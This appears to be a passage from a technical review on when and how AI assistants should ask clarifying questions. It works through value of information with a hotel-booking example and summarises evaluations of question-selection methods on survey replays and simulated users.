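V(belief) = highest, over actions, of the sum of P(goal) × worth(action, goal)

The value of a question is the average of V after the answer, minus V before it:

value(question) = average of V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now)

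In the hotel example, the standard booking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and the accessible one 7, so acting without asking is worth 8. If the assistant asks about access and gets a truthful answer, it books the standard hotel for the 80% of users who don't need access and the accessible one for the 20% who do. That is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 on average, so the question is worth 1.4. If it asks whether the trip is for work or holiday, it books the standard hotel whatever the answer, so that question is worth 0 for this booking, even though information gain ranked it first.

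An assistant with the right belief can always ignore an answer, so a question's value is never negative. No set of questions can be worth more than full knowledge of the goal. For the hotel, full knowledge is also worth 1.4, so the access question alone provides all the possible gain. With the error rates used above, errors in the answers reduce its value only slightly, to 1.28.

Value and information gain respond differently to the probability that a user needs access:

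| Probability of needing access | Gain from asking about it (bits) | Value of asking about it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gain peaks at 50%, where the assistant is least sure about the goal, but the value peaks at 30%, where the two bookings look equally good to the assistant. The gain is the same at 20% and 80%, but the value is more than twice as high at 20%. This is because a wrong guess at 20% leaves the user with an unusable hotel, while a wrong guess at 80% leaves them with a hotel worth 7 instead of 10.

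Information gain is a special case of value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that if the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true goal, the value of a question equals its expected information gain. This reward would suit an assistant whose only task was to state what the user wants. For most other tasks, the reward comes from the result, and many details of the goal do not affect that reward.

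Calculating value requires a list of possible actions and a figure for how good each would be under each goal. Information gain needs neither, so it is easier to use when nobody knows yet how the assistant will use the answers. The calculated value also depends on whose interests the figures represent. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) mentions a variant in which the system maximises its own utility, such as profit, and users may want to hide their preferences.

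### When a question is not worth its cost

Each question also places a burden on the user. Dong and colleagues express this burden in the same units as the value of the action and subtract it from the value of each question. The assistant asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts, so it doesn't need a separate confidence threshold.

If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, asking about access has a net value of 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the assistant asks. It then stops, because no remaining question could change the booking. It still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the purpose of the trip, so a rule that required low entropy would make it keep asking. If the penalty is 1.5, even the access question has a net value of −0.1. The assistant then books the standard hotel without asking, and one user in five gets an unsuitable room.

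Many systems ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, such as 95%. This rule doesn't account for what happens if the guess is wrong. Suppose only 2% of users need access, so the assistant is 98% sure that a standard hotel will do. If an unsuitable hotel is worth 0, asking is worth 0.14, less than its cost of 0.5. If an unsuitable hotel is worth −50, perhaps because the user would be stranded at night, asking is worth 1.14 and the assistant should ask. A fixed threshold gives the same result in both cases, so developers would have to set a new one for each kind of task.

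The effort a question takes is harder to weigh against information gain than against value of information. Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its information gain minus the effort it takes, which requires deciding how many bits a unit of effort is worth. Any fixed rate will be wrong for some questions, because a bit about access is worth far more to this booking than a bit about the purpose of the trip. Value of information also requires a conversion, since someone must decide how many minutes of a user's time a better hotel is worth, but users make that trade-off themselves and can be asked about it.

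### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the booking is final. Suppose instead that a user who gets the wrong hotel can have it changed, but the trouble of changing it subtracts 2 from its value. The 80% who don't need access keep a hotel worth 10. The other 20% end up with a hotel worth 7, or 5 after subtracting the trouble. Acting first is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.0. Asking first is worth 9.4 minus 0.5 for the bother of the question, or 8.9, so the assistant should book without asking.

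Asking first burdens every user, whereas acting first burdens only those who get the wrong hotel and have to correct it. A first attempt is in effect a question that most users can answer by doing nothing. For this booking, acting first is better as long as 20% of the burden of a correction is less than the burden of a question, which means a correction burden below 2.5.

Acting first keeps its advantage only if enough users notice the mistake in time. Those who need access make up a fifth of all users, and each one who notices adds 5, so acting first is worth 8 plus the fraction of them who notice. If more than one in ten miss the problem, asking first is better again. Mistakes about access may be easy to overlook in a booking confirmation.

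Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for corrections by simulating what users with different goals would say after seeing the assistant's answer. To save computation, they estimate the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely goal. This estimate is too high in the hotel example. The most likely goals have a probability of 40% each, so the shortcut gives a 60% chance of a correction, but only 20% of users would have anything to correct, because a mistake about the purpose doesn't affect the booking. The shortcut works best when each listed goal calls for a different action.

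### Looking more than one question ahead

The stopping rule above assumes that the assistant will act right after the next answer. This is called one-step or myopic lookahead, and it can make the assistant stop asking too early when several answers are useful together but none is useful alone.

Suppose the assistant avoids asking directly about disability but can ask about a lift and a walk-in shower. Everyone who needs access says yes to each question, and so do 60% of other users. Neither answer alone can change the booking, so each question has a one-step value of 0, and an assistant that relies on this value won't ask either one if asking has any cost. But if the two answers are independent among users who don't need access, a yes to both raises the probability of needing access to 41%, which makes the accessible hotel the better choice. Being able to ask both questions therefore raises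 the expected value from 8 to 8.54, before subtracting the cost of asking. The assistant needs to ask the second question only after a yes to the first, so it asks 1.68 questions on average. At a cost of 0.1 each, the plan is worth 0.37 more than booking at once.

Boutilier gives a more dramatic example, with utilities between 0 and 1. A user strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose one of six gambles, each leading to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe option worth about 0.75. Learning that the user likes one particular outcome leaves two possible pairs, and the best gamble is then worth 0.725 on average, still less than the safe option. A system using a one-step rule therefore gives every question a value of 0 and takes the safe option without asking anything. But if the user's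 answers are error-free, at most three questions would identify the pair and raise the expected value to 0.95.

Information gain avoids this problem because it counts progress towards the goal even before that progress affects the action. Asking about any one of the six outcomes gains 0.92 bits. This is a reason to fall back on information gain when all the one-step values are 0. The value of full knowledge can help decide when to stop. If full knowledge is worth less than the time and effort one question takes, no sequence of questions can be worth asking.

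A more complete solution plans the whole conversation. Boutilier treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for acting when the true state of the world is hidden. The hidden state is the user's preferences, which stay the same throughout. The system can ask a question, which costs something and returns a possibly mistaken answer, or it can make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of a belief, V*, is then the higher of two quantities:

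- the value of acting now
- the highest, over questions, of [average of V*(belief after the answer) − cost]

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of everything the system might ask afterwards. One-step lookahead replaces the V* inside the brackets with the value of acting immediately.

Looking several questions ahead takes a lot of computing. With five candidate questions and four possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means evaluating 20 cases, two ahead 400 and three ahead 8,000. Boutilier avoided searching during the conversation by computing an approximate V* in advance. For a small problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, this took more than three hours on a computer of the time. Choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. At the speed he reports, the advance calculation for a problem with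 20 outcomes and 30 decisions would have taken about 38 hours. The approximation was also so rough that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Faster computers shorten the calculation, but developers must still list the outcomes and decisions beforehand, which they can do for a booking form but not for an open conversation.

An assistance game extends this model by making the user a second player. The user and the assistant share a reward, but only the user knows the goal that determines it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a conversational version in which the user makes a request, answers questions, corrects mistakes and may decide when the conversation ends. The shared reward is the quality of the result minus penalties for the reading and writing the user does and the wrong answers they receive. The assistant can learn about the goal by acting as well as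 by asking, so the calculation includes the option of acting first and being corrected.

Once the assistant has a fixed model of how users behave, the game reduces to a POMDP and is just as hard to solve. Existing solvers also can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore return to looking one step ahead, which they acknowledge is myopic. The assistance game has improved what their assistant considers more than how far ahead it plans.

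### A recipe for language models

All these formulas need a list of possible goals, a probability for each, some candidate questions and predictions of how users would answer. A language model can supply all of them. The published methods differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes several goals that the user might have.
2. It gives each goal a weight, which serves as its probability.
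3. It drafts several questions, usually with a few fixed answer options.
4. For each goal and each question, it predicts how a user with that goal would answer.
5. A program uses the weights and predicted answers to calculate each question's information gain or value.
6. The assistant asks the best question or acts. If it asks, it revises the goals and weights in light of the answer and starts again.

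For "book me a hotel in Lisbon", the model might propose a business traveller, a couple on holiday, a family with small children and a traveller who uses a wheelchair. It might then draft questions about budget, location and access, and estimate how each traveller would answer them.

Choudhury and colleagues ask the model for a varied batch of goals, then remove duplicates and any that contradict earlier answers. They weight the remaining goals equally, take the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option, and use the second form of the information-gain formula. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use five goals, each scored from 0 to 10, and up to five questions. Dong and colleagues calculate the value of each question and set a maximum number of questions.

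Value of information takes more computation than information gain because the model must also propose an action after each imagined answer and judge how well it would serve each goal. Five goals and five questions give 25 imagined answers. If the model proposes one action per answer and judges each action against all five goals, it makes another 125 judgments before the assistant asks its first question. Developers can run these calls in parallel, but the user still waits longer or pays more.

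### Where the recipe can go wrong

The most serious error is to leave the true goal off the list. Suppose the model lists work and holiday but omits access. The standard hotel then has a value of 10 for every listed goal, so every question appears worthless and the assistant books at once. The real average value of that booking is still 8. The omission makes the assistant most confident in a case where it should ask. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a goal with a probability of zero keeps that probability after every answer.

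Language models are prone to this error because they tend to repeat a few obvious possibilities. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) gives an example from a guessing game. Given only that the person was known for contributions to the arts and not to science, a model made 200 independent guesses. They named just six people, and 93 of the guesses were Vincent van Gogh. Asking the model for a varied list in a single request helps. Generating new goals after every answer also helps, because it gives a missing goal another chance to appear, but the new goals are useful only if the assistant is still asking questions.

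Closed questions keep the calculation manageable because the possible answers are known in advance, but they make a missing goal harder to discover. A user who can only choose between "work" and "holiday" can't mention needing wheelchair access, whereas an "other" option or an open question would let them. To value such a question, the assistant can reserve some probability for "something not on the list". If that probability is 10%, and in those cases a standard hotel would be worth 0 but one chosen to meet the need would be worth 7, then asking whether anything would rule a hotel out is worth 0.7. If the burden of asking is set at 0.5, the assistant should ask. The 10% can't come from the list itself, but developers could estimate it from how often earlier users turned out to want something the model had not proposed.

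Poor weights can do harm even if the list of goals is complete. Kobalczyk and colleagues weight all solutions equally because a model's own preferences reflect the average user and may serve unusual users badly. But equal weights ignore what is known about which goals are common. In the hotel example, weighting the four goals equally raises the probability of needing access from 20% to 50%. If a question must add more than 1.5 in value to be worth asking, the assistant wouldn't ask under either set of weights, but with equal weights it would book the accessible hotel, whose real value is 7, instead of the standard one, whose real value is 8. Listing the same goal twice in different words has a similar effect, because that goal then counts double.

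Language models also revise their beliefs inconsistently. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a model implies different joint probabilities when it generates a goal and then an answer than when it generates the answer first. The two forms of information gain are equal in theory but can therefore give different results. Choudhury and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty over goals or answers, whichever is simpler, and this is usually the answers. For example, a model's probabilities for four answer options are easier to use than its probabilities for every possible paragraph about someone's taste in films.

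Inconsistency can also make useless questions look valuable. Suppose the assistant considers asking about pillows, and the model's estimate of the probability of needing access drops from 20% to 15% whichever answer it imagines. The standard hotel then appears to be worth 8.5 instead of 8, so the pillow question seems to be worth 0.5. Developers can test for this error by checking whether the revised probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, equal the original one.

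Deleting goals that contradict the conversation keeps the list consistent, and it made a large difference to Choudhury and colleagues' results in 20 Questions. But people sometimes give wrong answers. If 5% are wrong and the program deletes every goal that an answer contradicts, the true goal has only a 77% chance of surviving five questions. Generating that goal again doesn't help if the program checks it against the same wrong answer. Choudhury and colleagues therefore delete a goal only when the answer would be sufficiently unlikely if that goal were the true one. Lowering a goal's weight instead of deleting it would be safer still, but the program would have to keep more goals from turn to turn.

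The drafted questions also limit the result, since the program can only choose among them. Choudhury and colleagues showed the model its list of goals and asked for questions that divide them evenly. They found that this worked well for definite targets such as animals, but less well for film tastes, where the possible profiles overlap and questions can fit the particular list too closely.

Predicted answers may be cleaner than real ones. When a model plays a business traveller, its answer about the purpose of the trip will usually be "business", while a real person may be combining a conference with a weekend away. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but for simplicity they don't model this. In the hotel example, an error rate of 10% was enough to change which question gained the most.

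The program's estimate of a question's value also depends on the model's judgment of how good each action would be. If the model underrates the harm of booking an inaccessible hotel, the program will undervalue the question that could prevent it. Random errors in these judgments tend to make the program overvalue the question it chooses, because it picks the one with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. An assistant that compares many questions using rough estimates will therefore tend to ask more than it should.

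## Tests on the recorded answers of real people

A method for choosing questions works only if its predictions match what real people would say. Researchers can check this with little effort by replaying recorded answers. Newer replays score the method's predictions of answers withheld from it, whereas in the phone-use replay the short and full scores were based partly on the same answers.

### How a replay works

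Researchers train the method on the answers of most of the people who completed a long questionnaire and keep the rest of the people for testing. For each test person, they set aside some answers as targets. The method picks from the remaining questions one at a time and receives the person's recorded answer to each. It stops after a fixed number of questions or when its stopping rule applies, then predicts the targets.

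To judge the result, researchers need to know how accurate the predictions are with none of the person's answers and with all the answers in the pool. The difference between these two accuracies is the full-history gain. If accuracy is 70% with no answers and 74% with the whole pool, a method that reaches 73% after five questions has achieved 75% of the gain. That share shows how quickly the method learns, but the improvement is only three more correct predictions in every hundred.

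### VISTA's profile of a person

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that chooses questions about people's values and determines when to stop asking. It summarises a person as 32 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. A neural network, the encoder, calculates these numbers from the statements the person has chosen, such as "religion is important in my life". A second network uses the numbers to predict which statements the person would choose on other questions. The meaning of each number comes from training the networks to predict hidden answers, rather than being set in advance.

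Networks of this kind can fail by predicting the most common answers for everyone. To prevent this, the researchers created an artificial opposite for each person in the training data by reversing every answer to a two-choice question, and trained the encoder to give each pair opposite profiles. Another network uses the finished profile to slightly adjust the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so that the model picks the answers this person would pick.

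To choose a question, VISTA draws 64 possible profiles that fit the answers so far. For each profile, it estimates how the person would answer the remaining questions and the targets. It then uses the predictive form of information gain to pick the question whose answer should reveal the most about the targets.

VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining one scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start. For example, if the first question scored 0.10 bits and the fraction were one fifth, VISTA would stop once no remaining question scored at least 0.02 bits. The researchers chose the actual fraction using a separate group of respondents.

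### Three sets of answers, three outcomes

Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with a standard adaptive test that measures a single trait and stops when the standard error falls below 0.30. They used two real questionnaires, with a limit of ten questions per person, and one set of simulated food preferences.

The first questionnaire was the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The test group was 848 people from the US and the UK, with 131 questions to choose from and eight hidden answers to predict for each person. The second questionnaire was PrimeX, in which 858 Americans gave opinions on medicine, science and risk and answered general questions about what the world is like. There were 33 questions to choose from and about 14 answers to predict.

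| Questionnaire | Method | Questions asked | Share of full-history gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | VISTA | 8.1 | 93.5% |
| World Values Survey | Adaptive test | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX | VISTA | about 8.4 | 62.5% |
| PrimeX | Adaptive test | 9.6 to 10 | 58.3% |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA's eight questions achieved 93.5% of the full-history gain in accuracy, while the adaptive test achieved 42.2% at the best of five thresholds. VISTA's predictions were 1.65 percentage points more accurate, so the full-history gain must be about 3.2 points. VISTA therefore gained about 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the adaptive test at its best threshold and 1.0 at its usual one. VISTA had gained 1.4 points after one question and 2.3 after two. Asking all ten questions would have added another 0.32 points, which could be due to chance.

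The adaptive test stopped early on this survey because it had precisely estimated the single trait in its model. But one trait cannot represent a person's views on all 15 of the survey's topics, which include religion, immigration, trust and science. Further questions improved the estimate of that trait but added little information about the other topics. The test's share of the gain was 33.5% after one question and 34.8% after ten. This problem could not be detected from the standard error, which measures only the uncertainty about the trait in the model.

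On PrimeX, the adaptive test had the opposite problem. Its standard error typically stayed at 0.61 or higher, so the rule could not stop the test. A standard error of 0.61 corresponds to 2.7 units of information. The starting belief supplies 1 of those units, so ten questions had supplied about 1.7, or 0.17 each. At that rate, reaching a standard error of 0.30 would take about 60 questions, and PrimeX has only 48. Its questions are too loosely related for any one trait to explain much of the answers.

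VISTA could stop on PrimeX because its rule compares scores with each person's own first score and does not require a fixed level of precision. It was not clearly more accurate than the adaptive test, though. The adaptive test led after three questions and VISTA after ten, and the difference between their results at stopping could be chance. VISTA also stopped with more than a third of the gain still to come. A rule based on the first score stops when questions become much less informative than the first one. That may be too early if the remaining information matters, or too late if even the first question was barely worth asking.

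The simulated food preferences suited the adaptive test much better. Each simulated user had a taste for or against spicy food and vegetarian food, and chose between pairs of suggestions with some randomness. Because only two tastes lay behind every choice, one trait captured a good part of them, and the standard error typically fell from 1.00 to 0.18 over 20 comparisons. The stopping rule worked for most users, though the paper gives the figure as 85% in one place and 60% in another. On average, the adaptive test stopped after 10.0 comparisons with 93.4% of the gain it would have made from all 20, while VISTA stopped after 14.7 with 95.6%.

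The adaptive test was still less accurate than VISTA because, although it kept most of its gain, that gain was smaller to begin with. A method that knew each simulated user's tastes exactly would raise accuracy from 49.6% to 66.6%, a gain of 17 points. After 20 comparisons, VISTA had achieved 91.3% of that gain, or about 15.5 points, and the adaptive test 74.1%, or about 12.6 points.

### How much a profile adds

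The gains on the real questionnaires are small even with every available answer. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues gave VISTA about 130 answers from each person. The adjusted language model matched 64.9% of the hidden answers, compared with 63.3% when it used an average profile. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 73%. The network that predicts answers directly from the profile matched 78.9%, so the language model failed to use much of the information in the profile.

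The average also combines gains for some answers with losses for others. On PrimeX, personalisation raised accuracy by 11.2 points where the person held a minority view and lowered it by 3.7 points where the person agreed with the majority. Adaptive tests likewise helped most with people far from the average. An assistant that infers too much from a few answers could do worse for typical users than one that infers nothing about them.

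Putting the person's answers directly into the language model's prompt is a simpler alternative to VISTA. When both methods had all the answers, VISTA was 2.6 points more accurate on the World Values Survey, and the two were about equally accurate on PrimeX.

### Matching people to personas

VISTA needs thousands of past respondents to train its networks. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) instead starts with a fixed set of 2,058 personas, each a profile of a real American who answered more than 500 questions for another study. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads each profile and estimates how likely that person is to give each possible answer to each new question.

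The method assumes that a new user is one of these personas and gives each persona a weight, the probability that it is the right one. After every answer, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two personas, one devout and one secular, with equal weights. The devout one has a 70% chance of calling religion "very important" and the secular one 10%. If the user gives that answer, the weight of the devout persona rises to 87.5%. If the devout persona has a 60% chance of expressing great confidence in churches and the secular one 5%, the predicted chance that the user will do so rises from 32.5% to 53%.

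Because the language model makes its estimates in advance, choosing questions takes little computing. On a laptop, the program chose up to 86 questions for each of 17,692 people in about 40 minutes, or less than a fifth of a second per person. Most of the personas are redundant. Merging them into 200 groups barely reduced accuracy, and even 50 groups gave nearly the same accuracy.

The 17,692 people came from WorldValuesBench, a dataset built from the World Values Survey. The researchers chose five questions at random as targets, which left 86 to ask. They scored predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer. A lower score is better, and spreading the probability evenly over the four possible answers gives 1.386.

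| Method | 5 questions | 10 | 15 | 20 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Personas, same questions for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 0.998 |
| Best of four adaptive tests | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.005 |

With five adaptive questions, the personas predicted slightly better than the best adaptive test with 15. Part of this advantage came from the personas themselves, because they beat the adaptive tests even with random questions. The best adaptive test at five questions used three traits. Its one-trait version had a log loss of 1.074, which supports the explanation that one trait was too few for the World Values Survey.

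All these differences are small. A method that gave the true answer a probability of 36.1% every time would have a log loss of 1.019. The best adaptive test's log loss of 1.044 corresponds to a probability of 35.2%, and an even guess would give the true answer 25%.

By 15 questions, a fixed set chosen in advance predicted better than adaptive choice, and 20 fixed questions predicted better than all 86. Wang, Wu and Zeevi attribute this to the mismatch between the personas and real people. If the first answers put too much weight on the wrong personas, an adaptive method picks its next questions to distinguish among those, and the error grows. A fixed set does not depend on the early answers, so its questions are more varied. The researchers also simulated users by drawing their answers from the personas, which made the model correct by design. In that simulation, adaptive choice stayed ahead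 until no questions remained.

Overconfident predictions make this problem much worse. In one variant, the language model named only each persona's most likely answer, and the program assumed this answer was right 90% of the time. Log loss rose from 1.218 after five adaptive questions to 1.490 after 50, worse than an even guess. An assistant that treats its predictions about users as near-certain can therefore get worse at predicting their answers as it asks more questions.

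Personas make it possible to use a new question before anyone has answered it, which an item response model cannot do. But the results on real people depended on starting weights learned from 70,767 other respondents, so they do not show how well the method would work in a field with no past data.

Developers who have past answers can also train a language model on them. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) arranged each past respondent's questions and answers in a random order and trained a model to predict each answer from the ones before it. For a new person, the model simulates answers to each candidate question and estimates how much those answers would reduce its uncertainty about the answers it ultimately has to predict. In tests on opinion polls and student assessments, this approach outperformed the alternatives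 they tried.

### Answers in people's own words

The values questionnaires offered fixed options, but people usually answer an assistant in their own words. Mental-health researchers have replayed free-form answers like these. *ALBA* (Varadarajan, Sikström and colleagues, 2023) used nearly 900 people's answers to 11 open questions, such as how they had felt over the past two weeks. Participants replied with a few descriptive words and also completed standard rating scales for depression and anxiety.

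To use an item response model, the researchers had to turn words into grades. For each question, they trained a model to predict the depression score from the words, then sorted its predictions into eight levels. An adaptive test could then treat each level as an answer on a rating scale and pick the question with the most Fisher information.

Four adaptive questions captured more than 90% of the variance in the score based on all 11. According to the paper, the best fixed order needed seven or more to do the same, which would be a saving of at least three questions. Its detailed results suggest a smaller saving, because one fixed order reached a correlation of 0.949, or 90% of the variance, after five questions. The 11-question score also includes the answers used to predict it. Adaptive questioning had almost no advantage in predicting the separate depression scale. After four questions,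 the best adaptive and fixed versions had correlations of 0.739 and 0.738 with that scale.

Adapting made little difference partly because most people got similar questions. The first four picks came from only six of the 11 questions, and none of those six was about a specific symptom such as sleep or appetite. Broad questions about how people felt were more informative for almost everyone.

In *MAQUA*, Varadarajan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to ten conditions at once, including depression, autism and drug use. They collected answers to 48 open questions from 523 people with at least one diagnosis. One model estimated all ten scores from each answer, since a reply about sleep may help estimate both anxiety and drinking. The scores fell into two overlapping groups, one mainly about emotional distress and the other mainly about drug use and eating disorders. The method then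 picked the question that was most informative about both groups together.

The researchers counted how many questions it took for each score to stop changing much. Adaptive selection needed 51% to 87% fewer than a random order, with "over 48" counted as 48:

| Condition | Questions until stable: adaptive | Random | Correlation with rating scale after 8 questions: adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
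| Depression | 12 | 42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Drug use | 6 | over 48 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 19 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Autism | 6 | 43 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A stable score can still be inaccurate. The autism score met the criterion after six questions, but its correlation with the rating scale rose from 0.30 after eight questions to 0.37 after all 48. After eight questions, adaptive selection did better than random order for six of the ten conditions and the same or slightly worse for the other four. Random order is also a weak comparison. The fixed orders in *ALBA* came much closer to adaptive selection than random order did, so a good fixed order might achieve much of the saving here too.

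### What recorded answers leave out

The values studies use people's statements about themselves as targets, and what people say about their values predicts their behaviour only weakly. Xu and colleagues cite research that found modest and uneven links between values and behaviour. Attitudes predict behaviour best when both concern the same specific matter. For example, someone who says in a survey that the environment matters a great deal may still ask an assistant for the cheapest flight.

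General values are also only loosely related to the goal of a particular request. On PrimeX, people's answers to 18 questions about the nature of the world raised accuracy in predicting their opinions about medicine, science and risk by about 2 points. When the language model had to write those opinions as free text, the gain was 1.2 points. Such questions are even less relevant to a hotel booking, which depends largely on separate facts such as dates. A profile might help with matters of taste or tone that come up in many requests, and the effort of learning it could then be spread over all of them.

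Recorded respondents also cannot lose patience or refuse to answer. If a WorldValuesBench respondent had skipped a question, Wang, Wu and Zeevi removed it from that person's list, so the method never wasted a turn on a question the person would not answer. They also excluded anyone who had skipped more than a fifth of the questions. Varadarajan, Xu and colleagues recruited 1,041 people for the mental-health study, and 523 completed it. Records like these leave out many of the people most likely to find questions a burden.

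Fatigue can also make a replay look worse than real use, because people probably answer some questions in a long questionnaire carelessly. Someone asked only eight questions might think more carefully about each, which could improve the predictions.

A replay also cannot show how the order of questions affects the answers. Wang, Zollo and colleagues state that their training method assumes order makes no difference. The mental-health study asked its 48 questions in random order so that no single sequence would influence everyone in the same way. This spreads the effects of order across participants but doesn't remove them, and an adaptive method would ask each person the questions in an order that few, if any, of the participants had followed.

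## Tests with simulated users

An assistant usually writes its own questions, and recorded data only has answers to questions someone has already asked, so researchers test the assistant on simulated users, which can answer any question. Researchers have used these tests to compare ways of choosing a question, deciding whether to ask one, and training a model to do both.

### Choosing the question

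Guessing games make a simple test because the hidden goal is a single name and most questions about it have a clear answer. Choudhury and colleagues used 20 Questions to test BED-LLM, their method for finding the question with the highest expected information gain. One language model asked up to 20 yes/no questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and a second copy was given the target and answered. Each category had 100 targets, and the guesser did not have the list. The table gives the percentage of targets identified, averaged over six models.

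| How the guesser chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whatever seemed best | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Reasoned in writing first | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions by judgment | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| BED-LLM, ignoring noise in the answers | 76 | 55 | 42 |
| BED-LLM | 86 | 74 | 52 |
| BED-LLM, keeping guesses that contradict earlier answers | 33 | 29 | 18 |

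Across all three categories, BED-LLM identified 71% of the targets, compared with 30% for a model that asked whatever question seemed best. The paper's text reports an average gain of 37.4 points, slightly less than its results table implies.

When the model chose among BED-LLM's candidate questions by judgment instead of calculation, it identified only 39% of the targets, so most of the gain depended on the calculation. The calculation also needed guesses that fit the earlier answers. Without the step that deletes contradictory guesses, the success rate fell to 27%, below that of a model that calculated nothing. Even GPT-4o regularly proposed targets that earlier answers had ruled out, and it did so more often as the game went on.

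When the same model asks and answers the questions, it may predict the answers unusually well. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested BED-LLM with a different model answering, and it kept its advantage. This check is useful, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found a similar advantage in a smaller test with 15 animals and ten questions per game. Their method sampled 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and picked the question that split them most evenly. It did better than asking the model to write the best question or to pick the best of five. Weighting the 20 animals equally also worked better than using the model's probabilities. To check whether 20 animals were enough, the researchers applied the chosen questions to a separate list of 500. Those questions eliminated more animals than the other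 methods' questions did.

Another test applied the method to programming tasks. A request such as "write a function to search for an item in a list" doesn't specify whether the function should return the item's position or just whether the item is there. The assistant could ask the user to confirm a test case, or give an input and ask what the output should be. A correct program stood in for the user and answered by running each case, so its answers were never wrong. After four questions, the code passed more hidden tests when the assistant had chosen its questions by information gain. Part of the improvement may not come from learning what the user wanted, because worked examples can help a model write correct code even when the request is clear.

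In both of these tests, the advantage was smaller for more capable models, but in Choudhury and colleagues' results, GPT-4o gained slightly more from BED-LLM than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did. All the models in these experiments are now old, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from explicit calculation.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film tastes, which are harder to identify than an animal. Each of 200 simulated users had a written profile, and the assistant could ask five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions. The version of BED-LLM that ignored noise did no better than that model, although it had kept most of BED-LLM's advantage in 20 Questions. Answers about taste tend to be noisier, as in the earlier example about thrash and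 death metal.

### What other users' preferences reveal

Unlike a guesser in 20 Questions, who starts with almost no information about the target, an assistant may know a good deal about what people usually want. Bose and colleagues tested how much that knowledge helps. Their method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of the profile.

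The test users came from PrefDisco, a benchmark in which the task is clear but users want different kinds of explanation. For example, a physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat back pain, but the therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain advice. The earlier finding that 29% of attempts to elicit preferences did worse than a generic response also comes from PrefDisco. The models in that evaluation were among the best available, but they failed to ask suitable questions even when told to ask.

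Bose and colleagues used 100 problems in each of four subjects, with 50 simulated users per problem, and set aside a fifth of the problems for testing. CAPE could ask about 15 features of an explanation, such as humour, formal definitions or step-by-step structure. Users rated a feature from 1 to 5 or said they had no strong preference. On average, each user cared about only two to four features.

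After the five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote a response to fit the predicted profile, and a judge scored how well it suited the user's true preferences. The scores in the table are scaled so that a generic response gets 0 and a response based on the user's complete profile gets 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
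| Small model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results. The paper's main result is that CAPE beat the model trained this way by 12 points, but the third row is just as important. Assuming that every user was average gave 75.5% of the benefit of a complete profile without asking any questions. With five questions, CAPE did about 5 points better than this, and the reinforcement-learning model did worse.

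The average profile may have done so well partly because the users were artificial. A language model that invents thousands of people may make them more alike than real people are. In the earlier replays of real survey answers, however, a good default was also hard to beat.

CAPE's belief model, an ordinary linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, outperformed language models with 8 billion. When the researchers removed the learned correlations between preferences, the score stayed close to the average profile's score no matter how many questions the assistant asked.

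The choice of questions mattered much less. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones. On the judge's original scale from 1 to 5, random questions scored 0.01 lower than the best adaptive method in every subject, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. Any answer improved the predictions about other features, so choosing questions carefully could add little.

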